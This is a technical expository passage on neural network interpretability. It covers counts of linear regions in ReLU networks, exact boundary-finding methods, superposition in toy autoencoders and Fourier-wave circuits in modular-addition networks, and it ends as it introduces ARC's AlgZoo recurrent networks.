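Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, obtain their lower bound by folding the input plane, much as the tent network folds a line. Eight first-layer units fold the horizontal axis into eight equal strips, and the other eight do the same to the vertical axis, so 64 squares of the input plane map to the same square. The second layer folds that square in the same way, which brings the number of overlapping input squares to 64 × 64 = 4,096. The third layer's 16 lines then cut the folded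 square into 137 regions, and this pattern repeats in each of the 4,096 input squares.

Depth doesn't always increase the maximum number of regions. Serra and colleagues draw a network with three layers of two units each that has 20 regions, while six units in one layer can make 22. They also prove that if a network has at least as many inputs as hidden units, putting all the units in one layer allows more regions than dividing them equally among several layers.

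### Why real networks have far fewer

Hanin and Rolnick found that networks with random starting weights have far fewer regions than the large numbers in the table. With two inputs and N hidden units, they have about N²/2 regions on average, almost the same as one layer of N units, no matter how the units are divided into layers.

Making many more regions would require a typical unit to switch on and off many times as the input moves along a line. Its pre-activation would have to cross zero repeatedly, which takes either very large slopes or carefully coordinated ones, and random weights rarely provide either. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) also shows that when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the weights and biases of a network built to draw a sawtooth, most of the teeth disappear.

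Montúfar and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection. They point out that a region has some area, so small enough changes to the weights cannot remove it. The probability of getting a network with very many regions is therefore above zero, they argue, though it may be very small. This is compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's result, which is the better guide to trained networks.

Their theorem covers training only if slopes stay moderate and biases stay spread out, and they admit that nothing guarantees this. They therefore tested networks on a task where extra regions should help, memorizing random labels for random points in the plane. A network with three layers of 32 units started with about 4,608 regions, as predicted. The count rose during training, and rose more with more points to memorize, but it never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value. Training essentially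 failed on the largest set of points.

So 1,152 is only a rough estimate for GINN's network. Darlow and Storkey don't report a count, and some of the regions probably lie outside the picture.

### Drawing regions without sampling

A program can find regions by testing a fine grid of points, but it will miss any region that falls between the points. Exact methods calculate the lines and their intersections instead.

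Melnik and Pollack (1999), at Brandeis University, developed an algorithm for finding the decision boundaries of networks of step units. The units' outputs are constant between the first layer's lines, so the final decision boundary can only run along pieces of those lines. The algorithm finds all the lines' intersections, then keeps the edges across which the network's answer changes. The result is a set of polygons, or polytopes if there are more than two inputs. Melnik and Pollack (2000), in *Exact representations from feed-forward networks*, stress that this result is exact.

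One of their networks had 80 hidden units and learned to recognise points inside a circle of radius 1. Near the origin, the exact region it classified as "inside" approximated the circle well. But it also classified other regions at least 50 units away as "inside", and a plot limited to the training area would not have shown them.

Another network used three economic measurements to predict whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall the next month. It was right more than 80% of the time on its training data. In the part of the input space that contained the data, the algorithm found 28 separate decision regions, most of them tiny. Melnik and Pollack concluded that the network had enclosed scattered points instead of finding a pattern and would probably do badly on new data. They don't report a test of that prediction. The maps are exact only for step units, but the circle network,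 for example, was trained with logistic units.

For ReLU networks, exact methods work through the layers in order. Jane Street's program takes each existing region and tests every possible on/off pattern of the next layer, which means 256 tests per region for a layer of eight units and 65,536 for a layer of 16. Hanin and Rolnick's method adds one unit at a time and checks only the corners of each region. Because the unit's pre-activation is linear inside the region, the line where it equals zero crosses the region only if the pre-activation is positive at one corner and negative at another.

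The small network above shows how this works on a square from −3 to 3. The region where units 1 and 2 are both on has corners (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 3), and unit 3's pre-activations there are 2, −1, −7 and −4. The signs differ, so unit 3 cuts the region in two. In the region where units 1 and 2 are both off, unit 3's pre-activation is 2 at every corner, so unit 3 doesn't cut it.

*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) made this practical for large networks by restricting it to a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space. In a network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 units, SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds. In VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took seven minutes to find about 1,000 regions. Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, reports that cutting edges instead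 of whole regions was more than 20 times faster than earlier methods.

Because SplineCam is exact, it can also find inputs that lie precisely on a decision boundary. Humayun and colleagues did this for a network that had mistaken a handwritten 3 for a 2. Some of the images on its boundary between the two digits were clearly 3s, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place.

They also trained two identical networks, one to reproduce distances from a simple outline and the other from a convoluted one. The convoluted outline produced many more regions. Jane Street's animations similarly show a few polygons before training and many afterwards. These results may be compatible with Hanin and Rolnick's stable counts, which covered whole infinite planes for digit classifiers, while a picture covers a limited window. Training may move existing lines into the window without making many new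 regions across the whole plane.

### When the exact description is too long

The small network's seven-row table both describes the network completely and explains it, since anyone can read off the plateau and its slopes. A table for GINN's network would need about 1,152 rows. Each row's formula has three numbers, so the formulas alone would take about 3,456 numbers, nearly six times as many as the network's weights and biases. A reader would learn more from the description "a bottle with a diamond in the middle" than from that table, even though the description is inexact.

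A list of regions also hides what the regions have in common, such as the single fold that the ten-layer tent network repeats.

Even when no person would read the full list of regions and their linear formulas, a computer can use it. For example, a program can prove that a network's output never exceeds some limit by checking the formula in each region. The same approach can prove how accurate a small network is. *Hyperlyve* (2026) applies parallel enumeration to exact certificates of Lyapunov stability, a guarantee that a system stays near its resting state after a small disturbance.

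The regions also become harder to compute as the number of inputs grows. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that just counting them is intractable in general, even with one hidden layer. Slices avoid the problem by leaving out almost all of the input space. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) lists efficient slices of more than two dimensions as future work.

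Some researchers now summarize the regions instead of reading them. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes each region in a two-dimensional slice by its size, how elongated it is and how many boundaries it has. A reader can use these statistics to compare two networks, but not to work out what either would output for a given input.

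## Toy networks with more features than units

A response plot explains a unit only if the unit represents one thing. Hinton could interpret one hidden unit of the family-tree network as representing a person's generation because its weights sorted people that way. But many units in larger networks respond to several unrelated things.

A feature is a function that turns the input into a single number, such as how strongly an image shows a curve at a certain angle. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that networks represent features as directions in a layer's hidden space. A direction is a weighted sum of the layer's activities, and a single unit is the simplest case.

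This definition is loose, because "cat plus car" is also a function of the image. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) prefer to count a property as a feature if a large enough network would reliably give it a unit of its own. They admit that this definition is slightly circular.

A unit that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to activate it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a shape that all three share. Polysemantic units make weights hard to read, because a single weight between two units with five meanings each stands for 25 connections between meanings.

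Another unit in InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs, instead of keeping a pure car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. Later layers can still separate the two features as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

### Copying inputs through a narrow layer

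Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on networks in which every input is a feature by construction. The network has to copy its inputs to its outputs through a hidden layer with fewer units than there are inputs:

h = Wx, y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden units here are linear. Column i of W, written wᵢ, holds the weights from feature i into the hidden units, and we can draw it as an arrow in the hidden space. The output layer uses the same weights in reverse, so the pre-activation of output i is wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Each input is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

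With five features of unequal importance and two hidden units, the result depended on the sparsity:

| Sparsity | Inputs with two or more features on | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | the two most important features, at right angles |
| 80% | 26% | the four most important, as two pairs of opposite arrows |
| 90% | 8% | all five, as a pentagon |

Without the ReLU on the outputs, the network keeps only as many features as it has hidden units, at any sparsity. To see why, suppose one hidden unit stores two features as h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only x₁ is on, the second output should be zero. Its pre-activation is −x₁, which ReLU changes to zero, while a linear output would be wrong by x₁. The ReLU network makes mistakes only when both features are on. For example, if both are 1, h is 0 and both outputs are 0.

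Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate when it is better for two features to share a unit. If each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, the shared unit has an expected squared error of 2p². Giving the unit to one feature and always outputting 0 for the other has an error of p, so sharing is better when p is below ½. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because the second design could output p instead of 0 for the missing feature. Its error would then be p(1 − p), and sharing would be better only when p is below ⅓.

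### The pentagon

Suppose the five arrows have length 1 and are 72 degrees apart, with the first along unit 1's axis. The next table gives both hidden units' activities when each feature is on alone at full strength, then the network's outputs for three inputs. All output biases are −0.31.

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output, only 1 on | Output, 1 and 2 on | Output, 1 and 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
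| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit's response plot is enough to label the unit with a single feature. Unit 1 responds most strongly to feature 1, but it responds almost as strongly to features 3 and 4 in the opposite direction. An activity of 0.31 in unit 1 could come from feature 2 or feature 5 at full strength, or from feature 1 at about a third of full strength.

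When only feature 1 is on, the other four outputs are now zero. Its two neighbours have weighted sums of 0.31, which the bias cancels, and the other two have negative sums, which ReLU removes. The bias also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69, but lengthening the arrows to 1.20 and changing the bias to −0.45 restores it to 1. Elhage and colleagues saw the same adjustment in their trained pentagons. The output for a weaker feature is still too low. A feature with a strength of 0.5 gives an output of 0.28, and one with a strength below 0.31 gives zero.

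When two neighbouring features are on together, the unit-length version recovers both, because each adds 0.31 to the other and exactly offsets the bias. If features 1 and 3 are both on, however, their arrows add up to 0.62 times the arrow of feature 2, so the network misses both and turns on feature 2 instead. No output layer could fix this, because feature 2 alone at a strength of 0.62 produces the same hidden activities. The design works only because non-neighbouring features are rarely on together.

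After training, the directions of the arrows depend on which features occur together. In other networks with two hidden units, Elhage and colleagues found that features that always came on together tended to get arrows at right angles, and features that never came on together got opposite arrows.

They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. In the pentagon this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, and five features at 2/5 each use up the two dimensions. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, many features had values near 2/5, or near 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles) or 3/4 (tetrahedra). Many of these small shapes lie at right angles to one another and don't interfere, so we could draw them one at a time even though nobody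 can draw the 30-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such tidy geometry is at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

### Linear and ReLU hidden units

Turning the pentagon by 18 degrees changes unit 1's responses to 0.95, 0, −0.95, −0.59 and 0.59. The outputs stay the same because they depend only on WᵀW, the table of dot products between arrows, and turning all the arrows together doesn't change those products. So in a linear hidden layer, no unit's axis is special, and a unit's response plot partly reflects whichever rotation training happened to produce. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot WᵀW as a shaded grid, with a row and a column for each feature.

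A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the units' axes. Both units respond to both features, but no information is lost because the directions are still at right angles.

Putting a ReLU on the hidden units distinguishes their axes from other directions, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with ten features and five hidden units. When features were on at least half the time, each unit represented one feature. When they were on 20 to 50% of the time, the three most important features had their own units and the next three shared the remaining two. One of these turned on both units, and the other two turned on one each. When features were on 4% of the time or less, each turned on a different pair of units,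 using all ten possible pairs. The published drawings show the best of 1,000 training runs at each sparsity, so a typical run may be less regular.

Copying doesn't need hidden ReLUs, and the networks used them only where necessary. Elhage and colleagues chose a task that does need them, computing the absolute value, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two units per feature if features don't share units. Their network had 100 features and 40 hidden units. Each unit served one feature when features were always on, every unit served many when features were on 0.1% of the time, and both kinds of unit occurred in the same network at frequencies in between.

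One arrangement in these networks shows how a response plot can mislead. A hidden unit has incoming weights 2 and −½ from two features and outgoing weights ½ and 2 to their outputs:

| Input | Unit's activity | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

The first hidden unit disturbs output 1 only a little but output 2 a lot. A second hidden unit pushes output 2 down whenever x₁ is positive, and the output's ReLU sets any negative result to zero. Someone who looked only at the inputs that most activate the first unit would name it after x₁ and miss half of what it does.

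Mixed units can form even when a network has enough units for all its features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which several features came to share a unit in such a network. The random starting weights had put the features close together, and a training penalty that favours sparse activity kept them there.

### Plotting directions instead of units

A natural alternative is to plot activity along each feature's direction instead of each unit's axis. For the pentagon, a hidden-space plot with five labelled arrows is more informative than both response plots. It shows which features can interfere with each other, and its shape stays the same when the pentagon rotates.

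However, a plot along one feature's direction also picks up the other features. Along feature 1's arrow, the five features give 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Isolating feature 1 requires a bias and a ReLU, and works only if no troublesome pair of features is on.

Finding the directions is the greater difficulty. In a toy network they are the columns of W, but in a network trained on text or photographs nobody has a list of the features. Elhage and colleagues point out that we wouldn't know how many to look for. For a large language model, they imagine having to find a thousand or more times as many directions as units.

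The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activities from a few directions at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four types on artificial data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. On activities from real networks, autoencoders with directions or activity patterns restricted to random values did nearly as well as fully trained ones. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing the network's behaviour by editing a feature. A direction with a convincing label may therefore not be one the network uses.

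Some features may not be single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent certain quantities along curved surfaces or in several dimensions.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split the weights instead of the activities. For the copying network, the correct split has one part per feature, each with a single column of W and zeros elsewhere, because a column matters only when its feature is on. This method too requires finding the parts without being told the features. Networks that learn modular addition are easier to read, because their units plot cleanly one by one.

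### Do "compressed computation" networks compute in superposition?

Storing many features takes fewer units than computing many new ones. Shi and colleagues note that if only a few features are on at once, the number of units needed to store m yes-or-no features grows as log m. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing m features, such as the ANDs of pairs of inputs, takes at least on the order of √(m log m) units. Their bound applies to a network design that must handle every task in a family, and a single task may need fewer units.

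Such results don't show what networks learn in training. Newgas (2025) trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs through a restricted hidden layer, and in *Compressed Computation* describes the circuits they learned as dense. Most of the recent debate is about a different task.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU hidden units to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs. The obvious solution gives one unit to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, so it seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 units. Braun and colleagues already suspected that this might not quite be computation in superposition.

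In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to another part of the design. The network spread its 100 inputs over 1,000 numbers, using fixed random directions that were not quite at right angles. It also carried these numbers around the hidden layer to the output, where each input's value was mixed with a little of the others. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the hidden layer was in effect learning ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M represents this accidental mixing.

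When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the mixing. They could not fully explain how the network uses M, but these two tests are strong evidence that the low error did not come from computing extra ReLUs.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the mixing and changed the error measure. With squared error, the network again found the obvious solution and ignored half of the inputs, but when trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 functions about equally well.

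A higher power penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones. Under squared error, equal errors on two features are better than an error of 1 on one feature and none on the other only if each is below 0.71. Under the fourth power, that limit rises to 0.84. Every tested power above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave a shared solution.

In that solution, each feature turns on its own set of five to seven hidden units, and each unit belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To test whether the sets matter, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activities that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's units. The second feature then had the largest output for every pair of features with sets of equal size. A description that takes the sets as given and adds only three numbers (a weight for units in the set, a weight for units outside it and a scale for the output weights)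 had an error 1.13 times the trained network's. The obvious solution's error was 28 times as large.

This is good evidence that the network computes with more features than units, though only approximately. According to Shi and colleagues, it makes every output too small, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, which limits interference between overlapping sets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim can't fully explain why weights within a set differ, and they don't know whether the mechanism also works in deeper networks.

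Plotting one of these hidden units against the inputs would show it rising with 10 to 12 unrelated features. A weight diagram would be more useful, because each feature's set of hidden units would stand out as a few large squares in a column of 50.

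## Modular addition networks whose units plot as waves

In a modular addition network, unlike one with superposition, nearly every hidden unit has one clear pattern, a single wave in its weights.

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because the count restarts after 12, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. In general, a + b modulo p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

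### A late jump in accuracy

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a network with one hidden layer on addition modulo p. Its 2p inputs form two groups of p, one for each number to be added, and exactly one input in each group is on. The N hidden units have no biases and square their pre-activations. Each of the p output units scores one possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score. The network has 3Np weights, and Gromov tried many values of N.

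With p = 97 there are 9,409 pairs of numbers. Gromov trained on 49% of them with plain gradient descent and kept the rest for testing. The network first memorized the training pairs, getting all of them right while still failing on the test pairs. Much later, its test accuracy suddenly rose. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported such delayed generalization in 2022 and called it "grokking".

### Choosing the horizontal axis

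As in Hinton's family-tree network, each weight is the whole contribution of one input to a hidden unit's pre-activation. We can therefore plot a unit's weights from one group against the numbers 0 to p − 1. Before training the plot looks like noise. After the jump in test accuracy it is close to a cosine,

cos(ωa + φ), where ω = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the frequency, which is how many times the wave repeats between 0 and p. The phase φ shifts the wave sideways.

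He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, draw these plots for a network with p = 23 and 512 ReLU hidden units. The fitted cosines lie almost exactly on the weights. Each unit has one frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies occur somewhere in the layer. (Frequencies above 11 give the same waves at whole numbers as those below.)

The wave is easy to see in numerical order only when its frequency is low. With p = 23 and k = 9, each step to the next number moves 9/23 of the way through a cycle, so the plot is a zigzag. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, solve this by reordering the numbers. In this example, they would count in steps of 18, because 9 × 18 = 162, which is 1 modulo 23. In the order 0, 18, 13, 8, 3 and so on, the same weights trace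 one smooth wave.

A Fourier transform finds the wave without any reordering. It rewrites a list of p numbers as a sum of waves, one for each frequency, and gives the size and phase of each. A bar chart of the sizes has one tall bar for a trained unit and many short ones for an untrained unit. A Hinton diagram shows the same weights, but few readers would notice a wave of frequency 9 in a row of 23 squares.

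One tall bar doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. The input weights of the ReLU networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) were close to square waves, which jump between two values, while those in He and colleagues' networks were clean cosines.

### From waves to sums

Suppose a hidden unit has the weights cos(ωa + φ) for the first number and cos(ωb + ψ) for the second. Write A for ωa + φ and B for ωb + ψ. The unit's activity is

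(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

The last term is cos(ω(a + b) + φ + ψ), which depends on a and b only through their sum. The wave repeats every p steps, so the term is the same for a + b and a + b − p. It therefore depends only on the sum modulo p.

Now let the unit's output weight for the answer c be cos(ωc + φ + ψ). Multiplying it by that last term gives

½cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ½cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2φ + 2ψ)

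The first part contains no phases. It is therefore the same for every hidden unit with this frequency, and it grows as we add units. All the other products still contain φ or ψ, so they differ from unit to unit and cancel if the phases are varied enough. What remains from n units is a score of

(n/2)cos(ω(a + b − c))

For prime p, this is largest at exactly one answer, c = a + b modulo p.

The argument requires the output phase to equal φ + ψ. Gromov measured the difference between the output phase and this sum in trained networks and found that it clustered tightly around zero.

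### Three plus four, modulo five

With p = 5, the correct answer to 3 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, ω is 72°, and a hidden unit with both phases at zero has a pre-activation of cos 216° + cos 288° = −0.81 + 0.31 = −0.5 and an activity of 0.25. Its largest output weight is for c = 0, so by itself it would give the answer 0 instead of 2.

Nine hidden units are enough to correct this. If each unit uses a different combination of φ and ψ, with each angle 0°, 120° or 240°, the unwanted terms cancel exactly and the total score is 4.5cos(72°(2 − c)). Another nine units can do the same with frequency 2. The table shows the scores divided by 4.5.

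| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

The right answer's score is 0.69 above the next highest with one frequency and 2.5 above it with two. The margin grows because the wrong answers that score highest at frequency 1 score lowest at frequency 2.

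The gain is much larger for larger p. With p = 97 and one frequency, the right answer's margin over the best wrong answer is only 0.002, because the two are 1/97 of a cycle apart. With all 48 frequencies, the margin is 48.5, or about 1 per frequency. Fewer frequencies can also be enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that a random set of frequencies will probably give a good margin if its size grows in proportion to log p.

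Margins may also help explain why the waves appear. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that showing waves can solve the task doesn't explain why training finds them. A theorem by Morwani and colleagues, restated in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), covers networks of squaring units with at least 4(p − 1) hidden units. In these networks, the margin is largest only if every hidden unit is a cosine of a single frequency with the phase relation above, and every frequency occurs. The theorem doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches this solution.

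The derivation also predicts an unwanted term in the scores of networks that use the same weights for both numbers. In these networks φ equals ψ, so the product of ½cos 2A with the output weight contains ¼cos(ω(2a − c)), which has no phase and therefore doesn't cancel across units. He et al. show that when all frequencies are present, this produces false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. For 3 + 8 modulo 23, the scores peak at 11, with smaller peaks at 6 and 16. The network still answers correctly because it takes the highest score.

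### Testing the waves by removing them

A wave in a unit's weights doesn't show that the network uses it. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, uses such waves. Its attention layer combines the two numbers before they reach 512 ReLU hidden units. Trained on 30% of the pairs with p = 113, this network also generalized late, after about 10,000 epochs.

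The same kind of wave appeared throughout the transformer. A Fourier chart of its first layer of weights had six tall bars, but later parts made significant use of only five of those frequencies, so counting the bars in that chart alone would overestimate how many frequencies mattered later in the network.

Nanda and colleagues then changed the trained network and measured its error (cross-entropy, originally 0.00000024) again:

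| Change | Effect on the error |
|---|---|
| Remove any one of the five frequencies from the scores | large increase |
| Remove any other single frequency | no harm |
| Keep essentially only the five frequencies | 70% lower |
| Replace 433 hidden units' activities with single-frequency formulas | 3% higher |
| Remove the five frequencies' sine and cosine directions from the hidden activities | rises to 5.27, worse than guessing |

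These removals, called ablations, are much better evidence than the plots. They show that the five frequencies are necessary and that nearly everything else in the scores slightly hurt performance.

The same tests made grokking look less sudden. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network, the error began falling well before the ordinary test error did. The waves grew gradually between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400. Test error then dropped as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution. Their networks never generalized without weight decay or similar regularization, but Gromov's did, so not every design needs it.

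He and colleagues instead replaced ReLU with another activation function after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but with a straight line or a cube it fell to about 4%, the accuracy of guessing at random among 23 answers.

Shifting both of a unit's input phases, φ and ψ, by 180° reverses the sign of its pre-activation a but changes φ + ψ by 360°, so the output weights stay the same. The original and shifted units therefore cancel when the activation function is a cube, but add when it is a square. ReLU(a) equals a/2 + |a|/2, so the a/2 terms cancel and the |a|/2 terms add.

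Some claims about these networks rest on weaker evidence. *Assign and Add* (2026) plots one unit of another model beside Gromov's formula for frequency 11 and suggests from the near-perfect match that the model contains the same circuit. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* extracted the phases from networks that noisy training labels had kept at 0.40% accuracy, and idealized networks built from those phases reached 95.8%. This is good evidence that the phases were already in place, but it doesn't show that the original networks used them, because the rebuilding supplied the rest of the algorithm.

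### The ReLU layer as an integral

The derivation above relies on squaring, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain how ReLU units achieve the same result. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this for a transformer with p = 59 and constant attention, so both numbers reach the 512 ReLU units through the same weights. They also criticize Gromov for showing only that the weights have roughly one frequency each. That criticism overlooks his phase measurements, but he did not test his interpretation by altering a trained network.

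With equal phases, a hidden unit's pre-activation is

cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ) = 2cos(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)

The first cosine is the same for all units of one frequency, so it only scales their combined effect, and its sign makes no difference to the result. The second cosine contains half the sum a + b, and the ReLU layer has to turn it into a wave of the full sum.

Each unit's output weight is close to cos(ωc + 2φ). Apart from the scaling, the unit therefore contributes ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) to the score for c. Plotted against φ, this is a curve, and each unit gives its height at one point. If we draw a rectangle of that height for each unit, with a width that depends on the size of its weights, the sum over units approximates the area under the curve:

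∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(ω(a + b − c))

The integral over a full turn of φ equals 0.667 for the right answer. Eight evenly spaced phases give between about 0.60 and 0.79, depending on a + b, and 16 give between 0.65 and 0.69.

In the trained network, the phases are less even. Yip and colleagues ran every possible input and found that the relative error between the sum and the integral was 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also proved an upper limit on this error using only the weights, and treated the limit as a measure of how well they understood the layer. The limit was 48 to 70%, which is loose, but any limit below 100% means that the integral accounts for part of what the layer does. Much of the gap between the limit and the measured error arises because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the team could not calculate this cancellation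 efficiently.

The analysis was repeated on 151 networks trained from different random starts. In 100 of them, every hidden unit with a wave had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of those frequencies.

Most units also contain a much smaller second wave, at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer where the main wave is weakest. With the main waves alone, the scores would be nearly flat, and the network unreliable, for pairs of numbers where cos(ω(a − b)/2) is close to zero. Because of the second wave, a formula without this factor explained 98% of the variance in the scores, while one with it explained 86%. On a Fourier chart, the second wave is a short bar that one could easily mistake for noise.

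### One algorithm or several?

In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues argued that transformers can learn modular addition in two ways. In the "clock" algorithm, the scores depend only on cos(ω(a + b − c)), while in the "pizza" algorithm they also contain the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|. As with the many circuits in the XOR network, this result raised the question of when two explanations are really different.

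McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of one algorithm, which they relate to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 7 and 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. If they are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. In a network, each frequency similarly gives high scores to a group of answers, and only the right answer scores high at every frequency. This description fits networks of different depths and designs, partly because it includes little detail about how they compute the waves.

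In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong's group had published. For each network, they plotted the pre-activations of all hidden units that shared a frequency, using the directions in which the points varied most. Both plots showed the same disc, and two directions captured over 99% of the variation. A network with separate weights for the two numbers, like Gromov's, needed four directions, and its points formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The points form a disc when each unit has equal phases for the two numbers, and a torus when those phases are independent. The clock and pizza networks therefore seem to match at this layer, but a different network design can change the shape.

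The training method seems to matter less. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) found waves in the weights of a squaring network trained with a quite different procedure. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, compared many learning rules on ReLU networks with p = 31 and two hidden layers of 256 units. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation, but the number of units carrying it differed. By one measure, ordinary training used the equivalent of 154 units in the first hidden layer, while a rule that equalized the units' error signals used 254.

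Sager and colleagues tested the waves by removing frequencies and comparing the results with random choices. The ordinary network was 86% accurate with only its six strongest input frequencies and 40% accurate with only six random ones. Its accuracy was 19% without the six strongest and 62% without six random ones.

However, the shared formula explained only 57% of the variance in the ordinary network's scores and 42% in the equalized network's. Most of the remainder differed between random starts. The formula alone still gave the right answer for every test pair, so it accounts for how these networks can add pairs of numbers they have never seen.

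## Three networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

The wave formula for the modular addition networks of Sager and colleagues may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the networks' answers, but it is not enough to work out how often a network fails and on which inputs.

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a set of small networks trained to perform simple algorithmic tasks, as test cases for this more demanding kind of understanding. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers have also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but have not succeeded.

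All three networks take a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. For the list 0.5, −0.3, 1.2, 0.8, the correct output is the fourth position. The inputs are random draws from the standard normal distribution.

### Unrolling the loop

The three networks are recurrent, which means that their hidden units take their own previous activities as inputs. They read one number at a time. If hₜ is the list of hidden activities after t numbers, reading the next number xₜ gives

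hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(Uhₜ + vxₜ), with h₀ = 0

U is the table of weights between the hidden units, and v is the list of weights from the input. There are no biases. After the last number, each output unit scores one position by taking a weighted sum of the hidden activities, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score.

For a list of fixed length, we can turn the loop into an ordinary feed-forward network by drawing a copy of the hidden layer for each number. Each copy receives one number from the list and the activities of the previous copy, and all the copies use the same weights. This is called unrolling.

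| Parameters | Hidden units | Numbers in the list | Hidden units after unrolling | Accuracy |
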